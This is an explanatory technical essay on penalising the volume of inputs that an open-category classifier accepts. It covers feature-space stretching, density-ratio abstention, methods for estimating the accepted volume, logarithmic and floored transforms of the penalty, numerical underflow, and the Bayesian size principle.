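Yang and colleagues argue that a network trained only on tissue slides does not need the features that identify an image as a tissue slide, so training discards them. Their proof assumes ideal compression, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not measure the lost information directly. It is still fairly clear that unchanged features are a good space for excluding images from another field. Unseen classes that resemble the known ones, as foxes resemble dogs, are mostly accepted in either space.

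Even without collapse, a large distance in feature space does not necessarily mean that an input is unknown. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods based on feature distance conflate the two, and that this causes errors which larger models and more data do not remove.

### Stretching the space

Features have a second problem, which would remain even if every input kept its own distinct features. When a function f maps a region A into another space, the change-of-variables rule gives the new volume:

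volume of f(A) = ∫_A |det J(x)| dx

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales volume near x. In one dimension, this is the steepness of f. If f is learned, training can therefore change the volume.

Take the cats between 2 and 10 kilograms again and let x be the weight divided by 100, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network can replace x with a power of x:

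| Feature | Accepted interval | V |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.08 |
| x² | 0.0004 to 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| x³ | 0.000008 to 0.001 | 0.00099 |

Each step lowers V by a factor of eight or more, yet the classifier accepts exactly the same animals. The higher powers compress the cats into the bottom of the axis and spread the heavier animals over the rest. Gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss, and changing the axis this way adds no training error, whereas rejecting more inputs may add some. Volume is even easier to reduce in many dimensions. If the reference measure is uniform over a fixed box, halving each of 512 features divides the volume of the accepted region by 2^512, or about 10^154.

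Forcing the features into a standard distribution does not solve the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible function can leave the overall distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one. A bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps the stretching of distances between K_L and K_U, but in d dimensions it still allows volumes to change by any factor from K_L^d to K_U^d. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2 in ten dimensions, the largest factor is about a million times the smallest.

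Freezing the features before applying the penalty works, and this is possible in Turner's set-up because the encoder is already trained. A developer can also define the reference measure on the inputs by fixing a collection of them and counting how many the classifier accepts. Stretching the features then doesn't affect the count, which depends only on the classifier's decisions. The developer still has to choose which inputs to include.

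### Comparing two distributions

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the paper with the screwdrivers, proposed a rule in 2016 that avoids volume altogether. Her conservative classifiers compare p_train, the distribution of the training inputs, with p_test, the system's own prediction of the next input. Relying on the classifier for an input x has an unknown cost c(x). The only thing known about this cost is that its average over p_train is at most 1, which the classifier's performance on training data can establish. Declining to answer, for example by asking a person, costs a fixed amount k. The system uses the classifier on x with probability

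π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

and declines otherwise. It therefore rarely trusts the classifier on inputs that are much more likely in use than they were in training.

Under these assumptions, the expected cost of relying on the classifier is never more than d. In the worst case, all the cost falls on a single input x, where c(x) can be as large as 1 / p_train(x). The system meets x and uses the classifier on it with probability p_test(x) π(x), so the expected cost is p_test(x) π(x) / p_train(x), which the rule keeps at or below d. With the cost of declining included, the worst-case total is

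d + k · E_test[max{0, 1 − d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}]

where E_test is the average over the predicted inputs. The developer chooses the d that makes this total smallest.

Suppose 99% of the training inputs are ordinary dogs and 1% are wolfhounds, but the system predicts that the shares in use will be 80% and 20%. Suppose also that k is 10. If we treat each kind as a single input, the best d is about 0.81. The system then uses the classifier on every ordinary dog and on about 4% of the wolfhounds. The worst-case loss is 2.7, compared with 20 for always using the classifier and 10 for never using it.

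Stretching an axis multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios partly for this reason, but point out that someone must still specify the second distribution. A developer who makes it uniform must choose the space in which it is uniform, so the ratio again depends on the representation.

Taylor's guarantee depends on an accurate prediction of the test inputs, on losses that add up across inputs, and on the system's choices not affecting later inputs. She was also uneasy that the system sometimes uses the classifier on inputs that there is good reason to distrust, like the 4% of wolfhounds. Timestamps are another difficulty because every new input has a later one than any training example, so a system that took them into account would reject almost everything.

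*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses a batch of actual unlabelled test inputs instead of a prediction about them. Its bound on the loss is the usual bound for unchanged data plus the penalty for abstaining multiplied by the statistical distance between the training and test distributions. The developer must be able to collect inputs before answering them, so the method doesn't suit a classifier that has to respond to each input as it arrives.

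### Images and their causes

All of these methods draw a boundary around images, or around numbers computed from images. Yudkowsky argues that a conservative concept may need a boundary around the causes of the images instead. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs. A classifier that takes only the photograph as input must treat them alike, no matter how small its accepted region is or which space the developer measures it in.

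Yudkowsky wants the system to draw the boundary within its own model of what produced its training images, where a burrito could count as unusual because of its ingredients or how it was made. An ordinary image classifier has no such model, so a developer who wants it to reject a poisoned burrito has to give it another input that differs between poisoned and safe burritos, such as a chemical test result.

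## Estimating how much of the space is accepted

Once a developer has fixed the space and the reference measure, V is well defined but can be very hard to compute. The penalty also requires a new value of V each time training changes the weights, which may happen hundreds of thousands of times. The estimate must therefore take little compute. It must also change smoothly with the weights so that gradient descent can lower it.

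### Exact counts

The simplest method is to run the classifier on every possible input and count the ones it accepts. This is easy for the 256 images on the two-pixel grid, and still manageable for the 34 million black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. Checking every black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels would take about 585,000 years at a million images per second. Turner's example in *Open-Category Classification* is colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, of which there are about 10^473,000.

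The inputs a decision tree accepts can be counted exactly without running the tree on any of them. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features of the input, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. In Turner's example, the input is one grey pixel with 256 levels, and the tree answers "unknown" if the value is above 127 and "dog" otherwise. The "dog" leaf covers 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so V, the accepted fraction, is 0.5.

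With more features, each leaf is a box, and its volume is the product of its sides. A tree that accepts only the 4×4 block on the grid needs four tests, one for each side of the block. Its "cat" leaf has a volume of 4/16 × 4/16 = 0.0625. V is the sum of the volumes of the leaves that give a known class, so the amount of computation depends on the number of leaves rather than the number of possible inputs.

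Neural networks do not divide the space into boxes. Turner mentions extracting a decision tree from a trained network, but warns that the tree may be a poor copy. A ReLU network divides the space into polytopes and is linear inside each one, so the accepted volume can be calculated exactly. A program can find the part of each polytope that the network accepts and add up the volumes, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, timed an exact method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained to choose between four parking lots. Finding the region that the network assigns to a single lot took about 3,100 seconds.

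Probably no fast method works for every network. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting accepted inputs exactly is #P-hard even for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The paper adds that no fast randomised method can guarantee a small relative error for all such networks unless NP equals RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical methods therefore handle only small or special networks, or don't guarantee a small error.

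### Uniform random sampling

The next simplest method is to draw N inputs at random from the reference measure and calculate the share that the classifier accepts:

V̂ = (number of accepted samples) / N

This estimate is correct on average, and its typical relative error is

√((1 − V) / (N V))

For an error of 10% when V is 0.01, N has to be 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so photographs need no more samples than animal measurements if V is the same. But N grows as V shrinks, and at V = 10^−6 the same accuracy takes about 100 million samples.

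If the classifier rejects all N samples, the estimate is zero, and the developer learns only that V, the fraction of the space accepted, is small. The probability of N rejections in a row is (1 − V)^N, which is 5% when V is about 3/N. After 10,000 straight rejections, a developer can say with 95% confidence that V is below about 0.0003, but the true value could be 10^−5 or 10^−172.

Uniform sampling works best early in training. When V, the accepted fraction of the space, is 0.5, a thousand samples measure it to within about 3%. As the penalty takes effect, V falls and the samples stop landing in the accepted region. In pixel space, this happens as soon as the network learns to reject static. Turner expected random images to reveal little beyond whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction. A reference measure that gives more weight to plausible unknown inputs can keep V large enough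 to estimate by sampling.

If the developer can't sample from such a measure directly, they can sample uniformly and give each sample a weight w. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues check this kind of estimate with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). If one of 100 samples has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective size is about 4, so the estimate is about as unreliable as one from four equally weighted samples.

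### Measuring outward from a centre

Turner's preferred method, which he compares to lidar, measures where the accepted region begins in the latent space of an autoencoder. A program would start outside the region and move inwards along a straight line until the classifier accepted a code, then repeat this from the other side and along every axis. He planned to use a regular grid of lines. With ten lines per axis, each direction needs 100 lines in three dimensions but 10^31 in 32 dimensions. Turner recognised that the amount of computation was exponential and hoped that giving up some accuracy would reduce it.

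The idea relies on the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. If the accepted region is similar, a hole in the middle has little effect on its volume, so only the outer boundary needs measuring. Turner illustrates this with 10,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional unit ball, where the median distance from the centre to the nearest point is 0.9905.

This figure is correct. In k dimensions, a random point lies within distance r of the centre with probability r^k, so N points all lie further out with probability (1 − r^k)^N. Setting this to one half gives

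r = (1 − 2^(−1/N))^(1/k)

which is 0.9905 for N = 10,000 and k = 1,000. The effect is much weaker in smaller spaces. The part of the ball within 99% of its radius holds only 0.004% of the volume in 1,000 dimensions, but 72% in 32 dimensions.

Random directions avoid the need for a grid. Suppose that the centre lies inside the accepted region and that every ray from it crosses the boundary exactly once, at a distance r(u) in the direction u. A ball of radius r has volume c_k r^k, where c_k is the volume of the unit ball. A narrow cone that contains a fraction p of all directions takes up the same fraction of the ball, so its volume up to the boundary is p c_k r^k. Adding up all the cones gives

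volume = c_k × (average of r(u)^k over all directions)

Dividing this by the volume of the whole space gives V under a uniform measure. A program finds each r(u) by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length, so 1,000 directions take about 10,000 runs of the classifier, however many dimensions there are. If the known classes occupy separate regions, each region needs its own centre.

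The weakness of this method is that it raises each radius to the power k, which magnifies errors. A 1% error in every radius changes the volume by a factor of 1.01^k, which is about 1.4 for k = 32 and about 21,000 for k = 1,000. Turner hoped that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces would make it possible to prove tight bounds on the error. In that geometry, the middle of the region contributes a negligible share of the volume, but the estimate is also very sensitive to the exact position of the region's surface.

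More halvings can reduce the error in each radius, but not the error from directions that the sample misses. Suppose that in 32 dimensions the boundary is at distance 1 in 999 out of 1,000 directions and at distance 2 in the rest. Since 2^32 is about 4.3 billion, the rare directions raise the average of r^32 from 1 to about 4.3 million. A sample of 100 directions includes none of the rare ones about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then about 4.3 million times too small.

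In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) had the same problem with a different volume. They wanted to know how much of the space of possible weights is taken up by the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs don't change noticeably. They used the same formula and found that the estimate, although correct on average, is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. Even for a network with 4,810 parameters, the estimate was almost equal to the largest single sample.

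They explain this using an ellipsoid. In many dimensions, almost every random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the ellipsoid's squared radius in that direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes. The volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger. If 500 half-axes have length 1 and another 500 have length 10, the radius in a typical direction is about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of about 3.2. A volume estimate based on typical directions is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 10^350.

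To improve their estimates, Scherlis and Belrose sample directions more often if the network's outputs change slowly along them, then correct for the uneven sampling. They tested this method on networks with up to 31 million parameters, and it raised the estimates by far more than extra samples could have done. Larger estimates are nearly always better here, because an estimator that is correct on average and never negative has at most a 1% chance of being 100 times too high. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the truth.

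An estimate that is usually too low is particularly bad for a volume penalty, because the directions it misses are those in which the accepted region extends furthest from its centre, where overgeneralisation is most likely. A classifier trained on such an estimate could shrink its accepted region in most directions but leave a few long spikes.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. It needs a score s(x) that is positive when the classifier accepts x and negative when it does not, such as the highest known-class score minus the "unknown" score. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. Applied to V, it works as follows:

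1. Draw N inputs from the reference measure and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps, cancelling any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero.

Each full round contributes a factor of 0.1, and the last round contributes the share of its inputs that the classifier accepts. Twelve full rounds therefore give V = 10^−12. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per round, twelve rounds take about 120 million runs of the classifier. Uniform sampling would need 10^14 runs for a relative error of 10%.

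Webb and colleagues used the method to measure how often a network violates a requirement on its output, which is the same calculation as measuring how often a classifier accepts an input. They tested 500 requirements on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Ten billion uniform samples found violations for only 164 of these, while splitting found them for all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for uniform sampling. The method also agreed with uniform sampling on an image network with about two million parameters, but the inputs in that test were all variations on a single image.

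Under ideal conditions the estimate is correct on average, but with a finite number of steps the copies remain too similar to one another. Images with more pixels needed more steps. The program also has to stop at some point if it finds nothing, and in one experiment it returned zero for anything below about 10^−109, so a result of zero doesn't prove that no violations exist. When estimating V, the samples may also move towards one part of the accepted region and miss a separate part surrounded by low scores.

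Similar methods exist for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model would produce a chosen token (a word or part of one) on random text, even if it never does so in an ordinary sample. The paper compares two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the token.

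Turner had suggested something like the second approach. His idea was to record the distribution of each neuron's values on random images, layer by layer, and use it to predict what share of images would get each output. He suspected that this would be no better than random sampling, because random images rarely produce the values that an image of a cat does. Fitting each neuron separately would also lose the correlations between neurons.

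In Wu and Hilton's tests on small models, importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Averaged over eight kinds of text, its error scores were 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for extrapolation and 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess. A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), applies multilevel splitting to the model's final-layer activations instead of its text. It estimates probabilities from 10^−9 to 10^−5, which are far larger than the fraction of pixel space that photographs occupy.

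### Estimates with a guarantee

Model counting can give a guarantee even when V is tiny. Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, translates a binarized network and a property of its output into a logical formula with one solution for each input that has the property. A random hash function divides the solutions into buckets of roughly equal size, and a solver lists all the solutions in one bucket. If there are about a million buckets and this one contains 50 solutions, the total is about 50 million. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

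The running time does not depend on the true count, but the method only works on small networks. Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Training with this method would require a new count after every update.

Another approach builds one shape inside the region and another around it. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska described the inner shape in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023), and *PREMAP* added the outer one. The program starts with a box of inputs and replaces the bend in each neuron's function with straight lines above and below it. This gives linear lower and upper bounds on the network's scores throughout the box. The inner shape contains inputs whose lower bounds are all high enough to guarantee the chosen answer, and the outer shape excludes inputs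 with any upper bound low enough to rule it out. The program builds each shape in a separate run. It repeatedly splits the part of the box where the shape's estimated volume differs most from that of the true region, either along an input feature or at a neuron's bend, and recalculates the bounds on the pieces.

On the parking network, the exact method took about 3,100 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues' method took a little over a second for each shape. The inner shape covered at least 92% of the true region, and the outer one was at most 10% too large.

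Björklund and colleagues applied their successor, PREMAP2, to almost exactly the problem of estimating V. Their network had two inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and three outputs, two for known classes and one for outliers. PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to find an inner shape that covered 90% of the accepted region, and 2.9 seconds to find an outer shape that was at most 10% too large. The network provably accepts every input in the inner shape. The shapes' volumes are less certain because they are estimated from random samples, but in a separate test on image patches, 2,000 samples usually gave a 90% confidence interval less than one percentage point wide.

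Estimates for whole images are not yet feasible. In tests on 32×32-pixel photographs of traffic signs, Björklund and colleagues allowed only a patch of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels to vary, which is at most 108 of the image's 3,072 values. For a small convolutional network, their program reached its target for the inner shape within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original *PREMAP*.

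Other recent tools also divide up the problem. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the values that enter a neuron's activation function, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses boxes and parallelotopes (slanted boxes). The second paper lists a faster verification step and more flexible shapes as future work.

### Making the estimate trainable

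Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of accepted samples directly, because the count's gradient with respect to the weights is zero wherever it is defined. A small change in the weights changes every score slightly, but the count stays the same unless a sample crosses the boundary, where the count jumps and its gradient is undefined.

The usual repair is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a soft acceptance score between 0 and 1:

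a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x) / T))

The average of a(x) over the samples is then a smooth estimate of V. The temperature T controls how gradually the score changes from 0 to 1. For a softmax classifier with an "unknown" output, the simplest choice is

a(x) = 1 − p_unknown(x)

which is the total probability of the known classes. This is the same formula with T = 1 and

s(x) = log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)) − s_unknown

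Soft acceptance does not always match the classifier's decision. If "unknown" has a probability of 0.4 and two known classes have 0.3 each, the classifier predicts "unknown", but the soft acceptance is 0.6.

Here are four random inputs at T = 1, with invented scores. The slope is the rate at which a(x) changes with s(x), so it determines how strongly each input affects the weights.

| Score s | Counted as accepted | Soft acceptance | Slope |
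|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The count gives V = 0.5 and the soft version gives 0.47. Inputs near the boundary have the most influence, and the input the classifier accepts most confidently has almost none. This is a problem when penalising overgeneralisation, since a classifier can be extremely confident about distant inputs, like the horse in the cat and dog example. Raising T to 10 makes the slope at s = 5 more than three times as large, but it also raises the soft acceptance of the clearly rejected input at s = −6 to 0.35. A developer could start training with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

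Zhang and colleagues also replace the hard count with a soft score in *PREMAP*. Early in a run, the inner shape was often empty, so the hard count was zero however the box was split. The soft score showed which split came closest to certifying some inputs. However, they adjust only the bounds around a fixed network, so their results are not evidence that soft acceptance works as a penalty when training the network's weights.

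Soft acceptance also does not fix the sampling problem. If the accepted region is tiny, nearly all random inputs score far below zero, so the estimate and its gradient are both almost zero. Multilevel splitting can find accepted inputs in such a region, and Webb and colleagues suggest that such samples could be used in training. Directional sampling does not need soft acceptance, because the distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly with the weights. However, its gradient still misses the rare directions in which the boundary is far away.

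Soft acceptance over random samples is the most practical choice for training, with a reference measure under which V does not become tiny. Multilevel splitting is better suited to checking the classifier after training.

| Method | Size limit | Error guarantee | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Tiny input spaces | Exact | With soft acceptance |
| Decision-tree leaves | Number of leaves | Exact | No gradient, but quick to recompute for each new split |
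| Uniform sampling | Any network, if V is not tiny | Known statistical error | With soft acceptance |
| Random directions | Unreliable in high dimensions | Rarely much too high, often far too low | Possible, but misses long directions |
| Multilevel splitting | Tested up to about 2 million parameters | None with a finite number of steps | Indirect, by supplying accepted inputs |
| Activation extrapolation | Tested on small language models | None | Possible in principle if the fitted tail is smooth |
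| Model counting | Binarized networks, tested up to 51,410 parameters | Chosen tolerance and confidence | Too slow |
| Inner and outer shapes | Inputs with only a few features, or small patches of images | Certain about which inputs are inside, statistical about volume | Too slow for repeated updates |

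## Scaling the penalty so that it affects training

Turner introduced the transform g because V on its own would be too small to affect the loss noticeably. An increasing transform doesn't change which of two regions is larger, but it does change how much additional training error a reduction in volume can offset, and how strong the gradient towards that reduction is.

For example, the input space for digit images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier accepts a box that covers a length s of every pixel's range. Then V = s^784.

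| Side s | Volume V | Slope of V as s changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 784 |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10^−4 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 10^−36 | 10^−33 |
| 0.5 | 10^−236 | 10^−233 |

Turner's remark holds for most of this table but not for the first row. A classifier that accepts everything has V = 1, so with λ2 = 1 its penalty is as large as the loss from misclassifying every training example. Shortening each side of the accepted region by 1% makes the classifier reject 99.96% of uniformly random images and reduces the penalty to less than the loss from misclassifying one example in a thousand. Reducing the side length from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks the region by a factor of 10^200 but lowers the loss by only 10^−36. As in the earlier example with static and foxes, the bare proportion has almost no effect once the classifier rejects noise.

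### Four transforms

The next table compares four transforms of V: a constant multiple, the logarithm, the 784th root, and a logarithm with a floor ε = 10^−45. Each cell gives the transform's value, then its slope in s. All logarithms are natural.

| Side s | 10^36 V | log V | V^(1/784) | log(V + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^36 (8 × 10^38) | 0 (784) | 1 (1) | 0 (784) |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10^32 (3 × 10^35) | −7.9 (792) | 0.99 (1) | −7.9 (792) |
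| 0.9 | 1.3 (1,200) | −83 (871) | 0.9 (1) | −83 (871) |
| 0.5 | 10^−200 (10^−197) | −543 (1,568) | 0.5 (1) | −104 (10^−188) |

Multiplying V by a constant is the same as raising λ2, and it only moves the narrow range of s in which the penalty works. With a factor of 10^36, the penalty is 1.3 at s = 0.9, but about 7,700 at s = 0.91 and 0.0002 at s = 0.89. Because the region changes size during training, no single constant works throughout.

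Halving the accepted region lowers the logarithm by 0.69 whether V is 0.5 or 10^−200, so it never goes flat.

For a cube of side s, the root equals s, and for a region of any other shape it equals the side of the cube with the same volume. The cube's root has a constant slope in s, but it barely changes when the region's volume is halved. At s = 0.9, rejecting half of everything the classifier accepts lowers the root by only 0.0008.

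The floor leaves the logarithm almost unchanged while V is much larger than ε, and flattens it once V is much smaller.

### Underflow

Turner mentioned underflow only in a footnote to set it aside, but anyone who implements the penalty will run into it. Underflow happens when a number is so small that the computer stores it as zero. The smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^−45 in single precision, the usual format for training networks, and 4.9 × 10^−324 in double precision. V for the box therefore becomes zero when s is below about 0.88 in single precision and 0.39 in double precision. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the threshold is 0.98. Large multiples can cause the opposite problem, overflow. The slope of 8 × 10^38 in the table is above the largest number that single precision can hold.

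Taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't help, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The program may then multiply an infinite slope by a slope of zero and get "not a number", which spreads to every weight at the next update. Computing log V directly, without first computing V, avoids this. For the box, log V is 784 log s, an ordinary number such as −543. Programmers do the same for box embeddings, which represent concepts as boxes. According to *Box Embeddings* (2021), which describes a software library for them, multiplying the sides directly often causes overflow or underflow in more than five dimensions, so the library computes the logarithm of the volume by default.

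With soft acceptance over N random inputs, the corresponding formula is

log V̂ = log(a(x₁) + … + a(x_N)) − log N

and standard "log-sum-exp" functions can evaluate it from the logarithms of the individual terms. This also restores the missing gradient. Suppose that every sample has a score of −20 at T = 1. The estimate of V is then about 2 × 10^−9, and lowering all the scores by 1 reduces it by about 10^−9, but reduces its logarithm by 1. However, the logarithm goes on rewarding lower scores for inputs that the classifier already rejects, and N samples say little about volumes far below 1/N. A floor of roughly 1/N stops this.

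### How the logarithm rewards accepting nothing

Suppose that the cats fill a region of volume v0 evenly and that the classifier accepts a part of it with volume v. It rejects a share 1 − v/v0 of the cats, so without the complexity penalty the objective is

1 − v/v0 + λ2 g(v)

A classifier that accepts every cat has a loss of λ2 g(v0), while one that accepts nothing has a loss of 1 + λ2 g(0). If v0 is the volume of a box with side 0.9, it is about 10^−36.

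| Transform | Cost of accepting every cat | Cost of accepting nothing | Accepting every cat is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10^−36 λ2 | 1 | λ2 < 7 × 10^35 |
| log V | −83 λ2 | −∞ | never |
| log(V + 10^−45) | −83 λ2 | 1 − 104 λ2 | λ2 < 0.048 |
| V^(1/784) | 0.9 λ2 | 1 | λ2 < 1.1 |

Under the plain logarithm, the best classifier rejects every cat, however small λ2 is, because the training error can rise by at most 1 while the penalty can fall without limit.

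Whether training reaches this minimum is another matter. With λ2 = 0.01, an almost empty region only becomes cheaper than full coverage when v has dropped below v0 by a factor of about 10^43. On the way there, the cost first rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−1/v0 + λ2/v = 0, so v = λ2 v0

The loss is highest when the classifier accepts 1% of the cats. If gradient descent changes v directly, it moves a classifier that accepts more than 1% towards accepting all of them, and one that accepts fewer towards accepting none. A network that rejects nearly everything at the start may therefore never recover, so it is safer to add the volume penalty after the classifier has learned to accept most of its training examples. If λ2 is 1 or more, the loss has no such peak and keeps falling as the classifier goes from accepting all the cats to accepting none.

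A floor of ε caps the reward for shrinking the region from v0 to zero at log(1 + v0/ε), which is 21 when ε = 10^−45. If ε is a tenth of v0, the reward is only 2.4, and the limit on λ2 rises from 0.048 to 0.42. But if ε is far above v0, the penalty flattens out before the region has shrunk to fit the class. The developer therefore needs a rough estimate of v0, perhaps from the volume of a box or ellipsoid around the training examples.

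The root needs no floor because it can't fall below zero. Its weakness is that tightening the region from the whole space to v0 reduces the penalty by only 0.1 λ2, while going on to accept nothing reduces it by another 0.9 λ2. At the largest λ2 that still favours full coverage, the useful reduction, from tightening to v0, is at most 0.11 with the root, compared with 3.9 with the logarithm at ε = 10^−45.

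### What changes with cross-entropy

The calculation above uses the error rate, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Suppose that the classifier rejects everything outside v0 and gives every input inside it the same probability p of being a cat, leaving 1 − p for "unknown". With soft acceptance, V is p v0, and the objective under the logarithm is

−log p + λ2 log(p v0) = λ2 log v0 − (1 − λ2) log p

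If λ2 is below 1, lowering p raises the loss, so the classifier cannot reduce the loss by shifting towards "unknown" on every input. If λ2 is above 1, the loss falls without limit as p approaches zero.

Even with a small λ2, the classifier can still accept only a tiny region around each training example and keep the cross-entropy close to zero. Only the complexity penalty R discourages this, and the logarithm makes R less effective because log V falls without limit as V approaches zero.

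### Collapse in prediction intervals

Turner ran no experiment, so no one has reported a collapse under his penalty, but it has happened with a similar loss. Some networks predict an interval instead of a single number, and the interval should be narrow but contain, say, 95% of the true values. An older loss called LUBE multiplies the average width by a term that grows when too few values fall inside. This product has the same fault as the rejected product of loss and volume, because it is smallest when every interval has zero width. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) point out this flaw in LUBE in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, and report that their networks' intervals occasionally shrank to zero width.

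Pearce and colleagues add the two terms instead. They also count an interval's width only if the interval contains the true value, so that shrinking an interval that misses the value does not lower the loss.

Even then, training could fail. In one example, a network has a single trainable weight, ten evenly spaced data points and a target of 80% inside the interval. The best upper bound is 0.9, but gradient descent went past it because the hard count of points inside had no useful gradient, so every update narrowed the interval. Replacing the hard count with a smooth one fixed this. A classifier has the same problem if its developer smooths V but still measures training error by counting mistakes, which using cross-entropy avoids.

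It also matters when each term is added to the loss. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) train a network to predict intervals and to abstain on some inputs. They keep all penalties active from the first pass through the data, because when they delayed the penalty for values outside the interval, the upper and lower bounds crossed and stayed crossed. This suggests that the developer of a classifier may delay the volume penalty but should not delay the training error.

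Some training methods for classifiers that output a set of possible labels also use floors, but they penalise the number of labels in the set rather than the volume of an input region. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) criticises minimising that number directly, because the ideal set contains one label and the loss does not penalise smaller sets. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) penalises only sets above a target size. The equivalent penalty for volume is max(0, log V − log ε), which is exactly flat when V is below the floor ε.

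### The size principle

There is a statistical argument for the logarithm. Suppose that a rule h covers |h| equally likely objects, and that someone draws n examples independently from among them. Each example has a probability of 1/|h|, so the probability of all n is

1/|h|^n

if they all fit the rule, and zero if any of them does not. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a penalty of n log |h|. This preference for small rules is called the size principle, and Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, traces it to Bayesian models of human generalisation by Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others.

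In the guessing game with 3, 5, 13 and 19, "all odd numbers" had a probability of 0.97 under a strong preference for simple rules, and each of the three narrower rules had 0.01. If the four examples are random draws from the secret rule, their likelihood is 1/50^4 under "all odd numbers", 1/9^4 under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", 1/7^4 under the primes and 1/4^4 under the bare list. Combining these likelihoods with the original probabilities reduces the probability of "all odd numbers" to about 0.003. The number 99 is now very unlikely to fit the secret rule, whereas almost any threshold would have accepted it under the original probabilities.

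But the bare list has the highest probability, 0.87. The size principle does not prevent memorisation, so Turner's objective still needs the complexity term R, which corresponds to the negative logarithm of a rule's initial probability. Dividing everything by n, to match a training error that is an average, gives log V a weight of 1 and R a weight of 1/n. As examples accumulate, the preference for simple regions therefore weakens relative to the preference for small ones.

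The argument depends on how the examples were chosen. Under "strong sampling", someone draws them from the class itself, for example by searching for photographs of cats. Under "weak sampling", someone picks objects without regard to class and labels them afterwards, as with a wildlife camera that photographs whatever walks past. Then every rule that fits the labels has the same likelihood, and the size term disappears. The same would happen in the guessing game if the guesser had picked the numbers to ask about. A developer with such data can still use a volume penalty, but has to justify it by the harm of accepting unknown inputs. People seem partly sensitive to this difference. Fernbach found that they followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, though not consistently.

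Strong sampling also assumes that every member of the class is equally likely to appear, which is false for photographs. And it assumes that no labels are wrong, so the stray cat on the two-pixel grid would rule out every region that excludes it, even if it were a mislabelled dog.

The most serious difficulty is that training with a loss function selects one region, whereas the Bayesian models average over all the plausible ones. The likelihood alone selects the tightest box around the examples. If 1,000 examples are drawn uniformly from a box in 784 dimensions, the tightest box spans on average 999/1,001 of each side, so it contains only (999/1,001)^784, or about 21%, of new examples from the same class. With 10,000 examples, the share is 85%. Averaging over larger boxes would soften the boundary, but a classifier trained on the logarithm needs R or a floor to give it a margin.

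### Ellipsoids and flat regions

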